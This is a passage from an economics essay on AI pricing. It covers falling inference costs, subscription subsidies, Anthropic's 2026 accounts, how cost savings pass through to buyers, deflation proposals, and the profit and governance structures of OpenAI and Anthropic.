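The lottery loses some of the gain because it sometimes picks a person who values the service at 25 dollars over one who values it at 90, but users as a group are still better off than at the high price. In the queue, people wait so long that the lost time cancels out the discount, and the developer loses 1,500 dollars.

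A queue for AI does less than most queues to favour people with more time than money, because it usually means slow answers, and a company can leave its software waiting all night. Usage limits are a better way to ration, because a person's first few questions of the day are usually worth more than the hundredth. The one lasting advantage of a high price is that it pays for more chips.

Anthropic was short of chips in the third quarter of 2026, as customer demand arrived before cheaper long-term capacity was ready. According to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026), it bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts.

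Marginal cost can be higher than average cost, which reverses the usual argument about marginal cost pricing. Suppose a developer rents half its chips at 10 dollars an hour under an old contract and the other half at 20 dollars on short notice. Its average cost is 15 dollars per chip-hour, but each extra chip-hour needed to serve a new customer costs 20. A promise to charge marginal cost would then mean a higher price than a promise to charge average cost.

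### Cheaper intelligence, longer answers

AI of a given ability has become cheaper very quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) measured the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing.

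*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example from the report. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question.

How fast prices fall varies widely by task. Epoch AI's earlier study, *LLM inference price trends*, found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

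A developer might lower its price by cutting its margin, so a lower price doesn't prove that costs fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) therefore looks at open models, where competition among hosts leaves little margin to cut and falling prices are more likely to reflect better technology. It then removes the effect of cheaper hardware to estimate how much less computing a given problem needs.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) finds a much slower decline from 21,024 posted prices. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. Roodman follows a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index covers the prices of models across the market. Zhu's result is also fragile, because leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data shifts the index by two thirds of the measured decline, even though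 it hardly changes the ranking of models.

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task stopped falling, which matters more to users. Reasoning models write out long hidden working before they answer, and the buyer pays for it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that this working made up about 95 percent of the combined cost of reasoning and answer in the median run. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort on science questions increased that share from 77 to 86 percent, while such increases in effort often improved accuracy only slightly.

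List prices can therefore mislead buyers. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, compared the cost of running eight reasoning models on the same tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a 78 percent lower list price than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but running it on all the tasks cost 643 dollars, compared with 527 dollars for GPT-5.2. On one mathematics problem that both models solved, Gemini 3 Flash produced 12,335 tokens and GPT-5.2 produced 1,023.

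In the first version of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, which covered nine tasks, Chen and colleagues found that the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8 percent of comparisons. The share was 32 percent in the revised version, which covered 12 tasks. When they left out the cost of hidden thinking, 70 percent of the reversals in the first version disappeared. Even knowing this, a buyer can't predict a bill exactly, because the same model may use almost ten times as much thinking when given the same question again.

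List prices have also moved in both directions. Chen and colleagues put the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens at 6 dollars for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. By October, its successor Haiku 5.5 cost 60 cents, according to *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026). The price of the larger Claude Opus fell from 30 dollars to 24 between versions 4.6 and 5.5. But a million output tokens cost 14 dollars with GPT-5.2, and *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a price of 30 dollars with GPT-5.5.

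Researchers disagree about whether AI will keep needing a lot of computing per task. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that further progress will come mainly from giving models more time to think, which leaves users with a lasting cost that developers can't spread over more customers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of any given ability falls too fast for the burden to persist. Both can be right if each new ability is expensive at first but soon becomes cheap.

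If a developer commits to providing access to a service of fixed quality that costs it 100 dollars per user this year, the same service would cost it under 8 dollars per user next year at Roodman's rate. The developer could not count on that saving if it had promised to supply the best available model.

### Who gains from cheap subscriptions

Most consumers pay for AI through a monthly subscription with no charge per unit up to a limit, so they have little reason to hold back below it. If the ten firms in the earlier example paid nothing per unit, each would use 10 units instead of 8. The last two units would be worth 20 dollars to the firm and cost the developer 40 dollars.

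*Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a rough estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40 percent of the computing it uses for inference. On those figures, Anthropic earns about six times as much per unit of computing from its other customers, who mostly pay by the token.

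Megalaa and colleagues call the plans heavily subsidised but think they can make sense as marketing. Heavy users gain the most. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) cites an estimate that some people on Anthropic's 200-dollar plan use 600 to 1,500 dollars' worth of computing a month at API prices. These are mostly software developers, who would not be the first priority for help with their bills.

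The comparison with API prices may also overstate the subsidy. If running the model costs a fifth of the API price, a subscriber on a 200-dollar plan who uses 1,000 dollars' worth at API prices costs the developer 200 dollars, so the plan breaks even.

A subscription can become worse while its price stays the same. Megalaa and colleagues report that OpenAI halved the usage allowed on its 200-dollar plan and that developers can change limits without announcing it. Anthropic repeatedly abandoned planned cuts after OpenAI won users over by resetting its limits more generously. Competition protected subscribers here in a way that a promise about the monthly price alone would not have.

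Competition also lowered subscription prices in 2026. PYMNTS reports that in June Google cut the price of its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, after cutting its top plan from $250 to $200. Meta began testing its first paid plans.

Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that public indexes of token prices had fallen sharply by October, and raises weaker demand as a possible cause. If that is the cause, developers will have idle chips that they must pay for anyway, and each will gain by selling at any price above the cost of power. Users would get very low prices, but developers would not recover the cost of the chips.

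### What the accounts show

Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show how fast these costs can change. Nolan (2026) reports the main figures in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and Makhana Mornings gives the share spent on computing.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure, share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
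| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

By these figures, computing cost about 5.5 billion dollars in the second quarter and 9.8 billion in the third, an increase of almost 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Short-term computing made up about half of the third-quarter bill. This total does not show the cost of one more answer, because the same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next.

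Price cuts had a much smaller effect. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about 600 million dollars between the two quarters, while total revenue grew by 5.4 billion.

The operating loss includes 2 billion dollars in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The adjusted margin leaves out those charges and share-based pay. Anthropic also reported a net loss of 23.3 billion dollars for the quarter, mostly because notes that convert into shares rose in value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the company as profitable and dismisses its loss of 80 billion dollars in the first half of the year as the result of revaluing notes. Tully calculates that Anthropic took in about 3.45 billion dollars more cash in that half than it spent on operations and equipment.

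Anthropic has promised to spend far more in future than it has in the past. Its commitments total about 895 billion dollars, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another 150 to 175 billion dollars of expected computing payments. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. Nolan notes that Anthropic expects this capacity to replace expensive short-term capacity. If it does and customers keep coming, the cost of an answer will fall, but if customers leave, the same contracts will raise the cost per answer for those who remain.

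OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises its audited accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public. Revenue was 13.07 billion dollars and costs were 34 billion, so OpenAI spent about 2.60 dollars for every dollar it took in. Those costs include research and training for later models, so they do not show that OpenAI sold answers below their running cost. Korinek and Vipra warn that below-cost pricing is hard to identify in a young industry with high fixed costs and uncertain demand.

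### Whether there is a windfall yet

AI companies are not making the kind of windfall profits the Windfall Clause was written for. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about 2.5 billion dollars, a rate of 10 billion a year. The clause would require nothing from a company until its annual profit passed 100 billion.

Giving up that profit would not lower prices much either. With the same usage and costs, Anthropic could have charged about 15 percent less. At the rate Roodman measured, AI of a given quality becomes 15 percent cheaper in less than four weeks. For now, technical progress lowers prices for users far more than any developer could by forgoing profit, provided the developer passes the savings on.

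But shareholders have already gained. Tully reported in October that investors expected Anthropic's listing to value it at 1.8 to 2 trillion dollars. That value rests on future profits, but shareholders can become rich long before the company earns them. A pledge covers this gain only if it includes shares, not just future profits. The charge for matching employees' donations suggests that some of the gain is already going to charity, with employees influencing the amounts and the causes.

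### Tying a promise to audited cost

A developer could promise, for example, to sell access in poor countries at its running cost plus 10 percent, with an independent auditor checking the cost every quarter. The price would then fall as the cost fell, unlike the price of medicines sold at frozen discounts. The promise would also have to settle several points that the accounts above make difficult.

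The simplest version leaves out the cost of training and research, which is the same whether or not the developer serves poor countries. Customers there don't need to pay it as long as others do. A promise to all customers would have to include this cost, and the auditor would then need to decide how many years of sales to spread each model's cost over.

For chips, the promise should use the average cost of all the computing the developer buys for inference. Otherwise, the developer could assign its most expensive short-term chips to discounted customers and charge them accordingly. An average would also keep the price steadier when capacity runs short. It would not create more capacity, so the promise should also guarantee a minimum amount of use.

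A supplier that owns part of an AI developer could charge it more for computing and take its profit through those charges, which would raise the developer's audited cost. Cape Fear Advisors reports that close to half of OpenAI's total costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which is also a major investor in the company. The auditor should compare such a supplier's charges with what unrelated customers pay, rather than rely on invoices alone.

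The promise also needs a unit other than the token. An auditor could run a fixed set of tasks, such as summarising a medical record or correcting a page of code, and publish the cost of completing each to a stated standard. That cost also depends on the model's reasoning settings. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) finds that when a buyer doesn't specify these settings, default behaviour differs between models, even those from the same company. A developer could honour a low token price and still raise the bill by changing the default.

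Setting the price at cost plus a percentage gives the developer little reason to become more efficient. One remedy is to tie the price to what independent companies charge for running open models of similar ability. A developer with costs below this benchmark would keep the difference, and one with costs above it would lose money. The benchmark would be least reliable for a model well ahead of every open one, and in that case the auditor would have to rely on the developer's own costs.

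Developers will resist publishing those costs, with some reason, because rivals could use them to bargain with the same chip suppliers or to settle on a common price. The auditor could instead publish the cost of the standard tasks after a delay of some months, and report each quarter only whether the developer had stayed within its promised margin.

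## Who receives the gain when AI gets cheaper

A developer that sells at cost passes its savings on to its customers. People who use a chatbot at home keep the savings, while companies might cut their own prices, raise pay or keep the money as profit. Someone who never buys AI gains only if companies cut their prices or raise pay.

### How much innovators have kept in the past

In 2004, the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of new technology American innovators keep. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, he counted only profits above a normal return on investment and risk. His result depends mainly on two estimates, that innovators captured about 7 percent of an innovation's value in the first year and that this profit then shrank by about 20 percent a year as patents expired and rivals caught up.

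Suppose a new process saves 100 dollars' worth of resources every year. The innovator keeps 7 dollars in the first year and 20 percent less each year after that, and everyone else gets the rest. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the innovator's share of the total gain is about 2.3 percent. Nordhaus estimates that innovators' share was 2.2 percent in American business outside farming since the Second World War.

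That average covers very different industries. Better weather forecasting relies on public knowledge, so its inventors keep almost nothing, while a drug company with a strong patent may keep much of the gain. AI could resemble either case. Open models that catch up within months would erode a developer's profit faster than 20 percent a year. But a developer whose best model helped build the next one might stay ahead for decades. If it captured half the value in the first year and lost only 5 percent of that profit each year, it would keep a third of the total gain.

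Suppliers may also take a share. In an August speech, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh asked how much of AI's surplus will go at first to AI labs, chipmakers, energy producers and cloud providers, but he left the question open (Warsh 2026, *In Our Time*).

Nordhaus used his estimate to test the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Shares in technology companies had risen by about 6 trillion dollars, which made sense if those companies would keep 90 percent of the value they created. At the historical rate, the rise should have been about 400 billion. By the same test, if Anthropic is worth 2 trillion dollars and will keep 2.2 percent of the value it creates, that value must be about 90 trillion dollars. The comparison is rough because a company's value includes ordinary returns on its investments, but investors seem to expect AI developers to keep far more than innovators usually have.

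### What chatbots are worth to their users

Nordhaus's figure doesn't show how the other 98 percent is divided. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, measured one part of it, the consumer surplus of American chatbot users. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between 1 and 500 dollars. The shares who refused each amount form a demand curve. The median valuation is the amount at which half would accept, and the mean is the area under the curve up to 500 dollars.

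| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean value of a month's access | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value of a month's access | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users in the US | 99 million | 115 million |
| Value to all users, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that a third survey, in July 2026, put the total at 183 billion dollars. The number of users had grown since March, but the average value per user had fallen slightly.

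Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare these totals with an estimate that consumers worldwide spent 14.2 billion dollars on such tools in 2025, and conclude that users receive most of the gain. That fits Nordhaus's finding, but the survey leaves out what companies pay for AI and what they gain from it. Warsh cites reports that the two leading labs were selling tokens at a rate of more than 100 billion dollars a year by August 2026.

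Users benefit unevenly. On average they value a month of AI use at 124.50 dollars, but half would give it up for 11.40 dollars or less. If every user valued it at that median, the American total for March would be about 16 billion dollars instead of 172 billion. The 12 percent who refused even 500 dollars, counted at 500 dollars each, account for 60 dollars of the average, so they receive roughly half of the measured gain.

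The people who gain most are mostly heavy users. The median value for people who use AI regularly was $36.90 a month higher than for those who seldom use it, and using it at work added about $9. Income made little difference once the analysis allowed for how people used AI, and a college degree made none. Among people who already use chatbots, the gain does not go mainly to the rich, but the survey excluded anyone who had never used AI.

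Stated valuations have well-known weaknesses. Nobody in the survey gave up AI or received any money, and people often answer differently when the offer is real. They also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that compensation is the right measure for something people already have, and that any bias should be similar in each survey, so the growth is more reliable than the level. The 500-dollar limit may make their totals too low, but the average depends heavily on a few answers. Each person saw only one offer, so about 270 people saw the highest one, and roughly 33 refused it. The paper is also inconsistent about the 2025 median, which it gives as 2.27 dollars in some places.

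Another problem is that AI's value to one person can depend on who else has it. A student might refuse 100 dollars to give up her chatbot because her classmates would keep theirs, yet be content if the whole class gave them up. The question is also about losing every AI tool at once. Someone who would demand 124 dollars for that might lose almost nothing if one developer doubled its price, because she could switch to another. The totals are therefore a poor guide to what a price cut is worth.

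### Which households use ChatGPT

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses web browsing records rather than self-reports. The records come from home computers in over 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024.

| Households that had ever used ChatGPT | Late 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
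| Older | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| Younger | 14.1% | 24.1% |

Blank and colleagues describe a widening divide, and the gap in ChatGPT use between high-income and low-income households did grow, from 4.9 to 7 percentage points. But use grew proportionally faster among low-income households, so the ratio of the high-income rate to the low-income rate fell from 1.7 to 1.5. The age divide is more worrying, because younger households remained more than twice as likely as older ones to have used ChatGPT.

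The records leave out phones. If poorer families are more likely to use ChatGPT on a phone than on a computer, the true income gap is smaller. The data also end in 2024, before much of the growth in use.

Households that adopted ChatGPT seem to have gained a lot of time. To separate its effect from the effects of events such as losing a job, Blank and colleagues looked at browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on sites for tasks ChatGPT could do were more likely to adopt it later. Comparing households by this earlier browsing, they found that ChatGPT increased time on leisure sites but did not change time on productive tasks such as studying and looking for work. Their model of how people divide their time implies that adopters became 76 to 176 percent more efficient at those tasks.

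Price is unlikely to explain who missed out, because ChatGPT had a free version throughout. ChatGPT was also not obviously less useful to poorer households, which spent 10 percent of their browsing time in 2021 on the sites most exposed to it, compared with 11.2 percent for high-income households. Blank and colleagues suggest directing training or subsidies to groups that use AI least, such as older people. For a product that is already free, the kind of training Malta requires looks more useful than a subsidy.

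### When companies buy the AI

Most people will also encounter AI through the companies that use it. How much these people gain when AI gets cheaper depends on pass-through, the share of a change in cost that reaches the final buyer's price.

Suppose it costs a translation agency 40 dollars to translate a document, and AI cuts that to 20. Demand for translations follows P = 100 − Q, as in the one-market example. The table shows what happens to the saving in four markets.

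| Agencies in the market | Price before | Price after | Pass-through | Buyers' extra gain | Agencies' extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70 | 60 | 50% | 350 | 700 |
| Four, all using AI | 52 | 36 | 80% | 896 | 448 |
| Many, all using AI | 40 | 20 | 100% | 1,400 | 0 |
| Many, only one using AI | 40 | 40 | 0% | 0 | 1,200 |

The four agencies each decide how many documents to translate, taking the others' output as given. With many agencies, competition holds the price at cost. If only one agency has AI, it can charge just under its rivals' cost of 40 dollars and keep the saving, so buyers gain almost nothing until its rivals adopt AI too. Even strong competition can therefore take time to lower prices.

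The result for a single agency also depends on the shape of demand. If the elasticity were 3 at every price, a monopolist would charge one and a half times its cost. When its cost fell from 40 dollars to 20, its price would fall from 60 dollars to 30, which is more than the whole saving. High pass-through therefore does not prove that competition is strong.

The developer first decides how much of the saving to pass on. If its cost per document falls by $10, it may cut its price to the agency by only $5. An agency that passes on half of that would charge its customers $2.50 less. In Jackson and Kanik's monopoly model, AI costs buyers as much as the workers it replaces. If AI became twice as productive and wages did not change, the developer would keep the whole saving. The price in the model falls only when those workers' pay falls, so companies that buy AI save money only when workers earn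 less.

Sellers may also be slow to react to one another. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) studies AI sellers that differ in how often they can change prices and how quickly they see what rivals charge. In one case, prices fell by less than costs. The study tested only one size of cost reduction, so it can't give a general rate of pass-through.

AI might change how hard companies compete. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, found that larger and more productive firms are more likely to adopt AI pricing tools, and that adopters then grow faster and become more profitable. The finance professor Jeremy Siegel expects personal AI agents to negotiate better deals for consumers (Pringle (2026), *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*). New companies may also add to the competition. Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost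 Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition* describes research in which start-up growth in industries highly exposed to AI was about 9 percentage points above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025. But many start-ups fail, and the new ones will lower prices only if enough of them survive.

### Whether prices or wages have moved

Past productivity gains reached buyers to some extent. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) reports that producer prices rose more slowly in industries where productivity grew unusually fast than in other industries.

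AI shows some sign of the same pattern. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, compared the quarter of American industries that use AI most with the rest. In 2022 and 2023, prices in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than in the others, after allowing for earlier trends. Labour's share of costs also fell more in the AI-intensive industries. Swedroe describes a study of Europe which found that producer-price inflation was 0.3 to 0.6 points lower when the share of firms using AI was 10 points higher.

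Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused the difference, and AI probably caused little of it. ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. Energy prices had surged earlier that year, which would have raised prices most in industries that burn a lot of fuel, regardless of how much they used AI.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) found the opposite. After late 2022, producer prices rose about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in American industries whose work AI could most easily do. Highfill and Samuels rank industries by how much AI they report using, while Abo-Zaid ranks them by the kind of tasks their workers do, so a law firm could rank high in Abo-Zaid's study without using any AI. Abo-Zaid also points out that companies adopting AI must pay for computing, software and reorganisation before they save anything.

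AI has so far raised prices in the economy as a whole. Federal Reserve staff found that demand from data centres had pushed up the prices of memory chips and other equipment enough to lift overall inflation (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added 0.3 percentage points to one measure of annual consumer inflation and 0.1 points to another (Fortune, 2026). Fed governor Lisa Cook has also linked AI investment to higher prices for electricity, water and construction labour (Axios, 2026, *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*). She expects this pressure to continue for now, but she also expects productivity gains to slow inflation modestly within a few years (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*).

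Workers have not clearly received the savings either, though most have not lost much pay so far. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, reviews experiments in which AI cut task times by 15 to more than 50 percent. It finds little evidence that wages fell across the economy through 2025, and the clearest effects were on entry-level jobs in a few occupations. A New York Fed study of job postings, summarised by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), found little sign of weaker demand for workers in jobs exposed to AI.

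Companies may be keeping some of the savings. Warsh notes that profits at S&P 500 companies grew by more than 20 percent in a year and that margins are high by historical standards. But AI is only one possible cause, and Carollo and colleagues think its effect on national productivity is still small. If so, most companies have not yet saved enough from AI for customers to notice, and it is too early for a fair test of whether they pass their savings on.

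### People whom low prices miss

People who spend little on a service save little when AI makes it cheaper. Suppose AI cuts the price of a group of services by 20 percent. A household that spends 1,000 dollars a year on them saves 200, and one that spends 45,000 saves 9,000. If the first household's total spending is 20,000 dollars and the second's is 150,000, the richer household also saves more as a share of its budget, 6 percent against 1 percent. The poorer household could save the larger share if AI mainly lowered the price of things that take up much of a poor family's budget, such as food. Donations could still help people who buy almost nothing.

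CBS News' *AI is driving up consumer prices* (2026) reports that investment in AI is making smartphones and other gadgets more expensive. Data centres are buying the same memory chips that phones use, so even people who have never used AI pay more for their next phone.

Workers whose pay falls can lose even when prices fall. If a proofreader spends a tenth of her income on things AI can make, getting them all for free would not make up for a 20 percent pay cut. If the price were high, she would face both lower pay and a high price, the double harm that Athey and Scott Morton describe. Lehr and Restrepo's welfare weights by occupation would not capture her loss.

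### Letting the general price level fall

Some economists think that if central banks let prices fall, people could share in the gains from AI without taxes or pledges. Jang makes this case in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, using George Selgin's 1997 book *Less Than Zero* and more recent work by the economist David Beckworth.

Central banks usually aim for inflation of about 2 percent. When productivity rises, they have to create extra money to stop prices from falling. Selgin argues that this pushes interest rates too low and encourages investments that later fail. He would keep total spending growing steadily and let prices fall when the economy produces more. He distinguishes this kind of deflation from that of the 1930s, when prices fell because people spent less. Between 1873 and 1896, American prices fell by nearly 30 percent while output and real wages rose.

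Beckworth applies the idea to a future in which AI makes output grow by 6 percent a year. If the central bank held total spending growth to 4 percent, prices would fall by about 2 percent a year. Everyone could buy a little more with each dollar every year, and no government would have to decide who deserved a share.

Falling prices cause a problem because debts and wages are fixed in dollars. With inflation of 2 percent a year, a debt of 100,000 dollars shrinks in ten years to 82,000 in today's money. If prices fall by 2 percent a year instead, it grows to about 122,000. New loans could carry lower interest rates, but people who had already borrowed at a fixed rate would lose and their lenders would gain. Beckworth replies that incomes would still grow by 4 percent a year, so borrowers could keep up their payments. That is true on average, but a copywriter with a mortgage and a shrinking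 salary would find it harder to pay.

Falling prices would also mean that her employer had to cut her pay more to keep her. Suppose the market value of her work falls by 3 percent a year after inflation. With 2 percent inflation, the employer can cut her pay by about 1 percent. With prices falling by 2 percent, it would have to cut her pay by about 5 percent, and many employers would rather dismiss people than make cuts that size. Selgin expects his rule to reduce the need for disruptive changes in wages. That may be true where pay follows average productivity, but it is least likely to be true in the jobs AI replaces.

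The average worker might gain equally under either policy. If output grows by 6 percent and the population stays the same, incomes could rise by 8 percent while prices rise by 2, or by 4 percent while prices fall by 2. Either way, people can buy about 6 percent more. Falling prices mainly help those whose incomes or savings are fixed in dollars, such as a pensioner who receives 1,000 dollars a month for life. Some of these people would otherwise miss out, but borrowers pay for part of their gain.

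Jang accepts that the plan depends on competition. If one AI company set prices across the economy, it could keep the savings, and a central bank that held spending steady would not stop it. Jang also accepts that cheap goods don't help people with no income, and would combine falling prices with other support for them.

The Federal Reserve shows no sign of trying the idea. Warsh calls its 2 percent inflation goal "a firm, fixed target". As long as the Fed meets that target, the general price level will keep rising even if AI makes some things much cheaper. A household will then be better off only if its income rises faster than the prices it pays.

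## Whether promises of cheap access last and when wide access is unsafe

A business that reorganises itself around cheap AI is vulnerable to later price rises. The free subscriptions in India turn into paid ones after a year unless the user cancels. A developer that sells at cost today may also have commercial reasons to stop.

### Why a low price may not last

People who buy shares in a developer pay for the profits they expect. Suppose the monopolist in the one-market example earns 1,600 dollars a year, and investors buy the whole company for ten times that, or 16,000 dollars. If the company then cuts its price to cost, the founders keep the 16,000 dollars but the new owners earn nothing, so they will fight the cut. A developer that wants to keep prices low should therefore bind itself to low prices before it sells shares, so that buyers pay less for them.

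Anthropic took on many new owners in November 2026, when it listed its shares and raised a record 81.3 billion dollars, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the listing, Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advised business customers to resist long contracts and watch for increases in usage-based costs. A long contract with a fixed price would protect them better.

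Developers may also be tempted to raise prices when customers can't easily leave. A hospital that has connected an AI agent to its records and trained its staff to use it would lose time and money by switching. Suppose it buys one unit a year for two years, each unit costs 20 dollars to supply, and switching after the first year would cost the hospital 15 dollars. In the second year, its supplier can charge almost 35 dollars without losing the hospital to a rival that charges 20. Developers competing for new customers will therefore offer the first year for as little as 5 dollars. The hospital pays about 40 dollars in total, as it would have without the switching cost, but if it budgeted 5 dollars for the second year, it will be almost 30 dollars short.

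So far, businesses that buy access to models through OpenRouter seem to switch readily, judging by the turnover Demirer and colleagues found. An agent that has spent years learning how a company works would be harder to replace.

A developer can also price below cost to drive out its rivals, which economists call predatory pricing. If the monopolist charged 10 dollars a unit, it would sell 90 units and lose 900 dollars a year. After two years, it could recover its losses in less than 14 months at the monopoly price, provided no rival returned. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court required anyone alleging predatory pricing to show both that the price was below cost and that the seller had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses.

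A developer might set a low price out of generosity, or to drive out competitors and raise the price later. At first, the two look the same. A binding promise to keep the price low would distinguish them, because a predatory developer needs to raise it later. Open models also make predation less attractive, because other companies can still host a developer's open model after the developer fails.

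### OpenAI's profit cap

A voluntary limit on investors' returns can disappear before it has cost them anything, as happened at OpenAI. The company was founded as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars. It capped the returns of its first investors at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

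OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds and negotiated them with each investor. By 2021, Altman was saying the cap was in single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. OpenAI also warned in the 2019 announcement that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

In 2023, The Economist reported a rule change that would raise the cap by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling it in less than four years. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would replace capped returns with ordinary shares. In a letter to employees (OpenAI, 2025), Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world of many great AI companies. He also expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to make its services widely available.

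The point about competition is weak. If many strong companies compete, profits will probably stay modest, and a cap costs investors little. Removing the cap matters most if one company pulls far ahead, which is the case the cap was designed for.

The need for money is a better explanation. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if the restructuring had failed. The Information noted that uncapped returns also made a stock market listing possible again, which OpenAI's investors generally wanted.

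OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

Whether the Foundation gained depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the most that investors and employees could have collected under their caps was 600 billion dollars. Leaving aside any new shares, the nonprofit would receive:

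| Value of OpenAI | With the caps | With a 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $810 billion | $210 billion | $210 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI says only that the number of extra shares is significant, so the last figure in the table is too low by an unknown amount.

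The stake gives the Foundation money to spend now. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced an initial commitment of 25 billion dollars to health and to protecting society from AI's risks. But the public gave up most of its claim on a windfall. Neither the cap nor the stake limited OpenAI's prices, since both divide profits after customers have paid.

### What binds OpenAI and Anthropic now

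The state attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring obtained many conditions, but none limits prices. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) deals mainly with control, safety and the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Only the Foundation gets a firm right of access. The company must supply, free of charge, the models, APIs and staff that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

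The Foundation could perhaps use this right to run a free service for clinics in poor countries. But almost all of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to demand a costly service from a company they oversee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, found that ten months after the restructuring OpenAI had still not named a second director to sit only on the Foundation's board, which it had promised to do within a year.

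OpenAI's mission is too general to determine what it should charge. The company could argue that low prices benefit humanity, or that high prices do because they fund research. The mission statement has also changed six times in nine years of tax filings, by Fortune's (2026) count, and the last change removed all references to safety.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business is now one too. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the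 trust.

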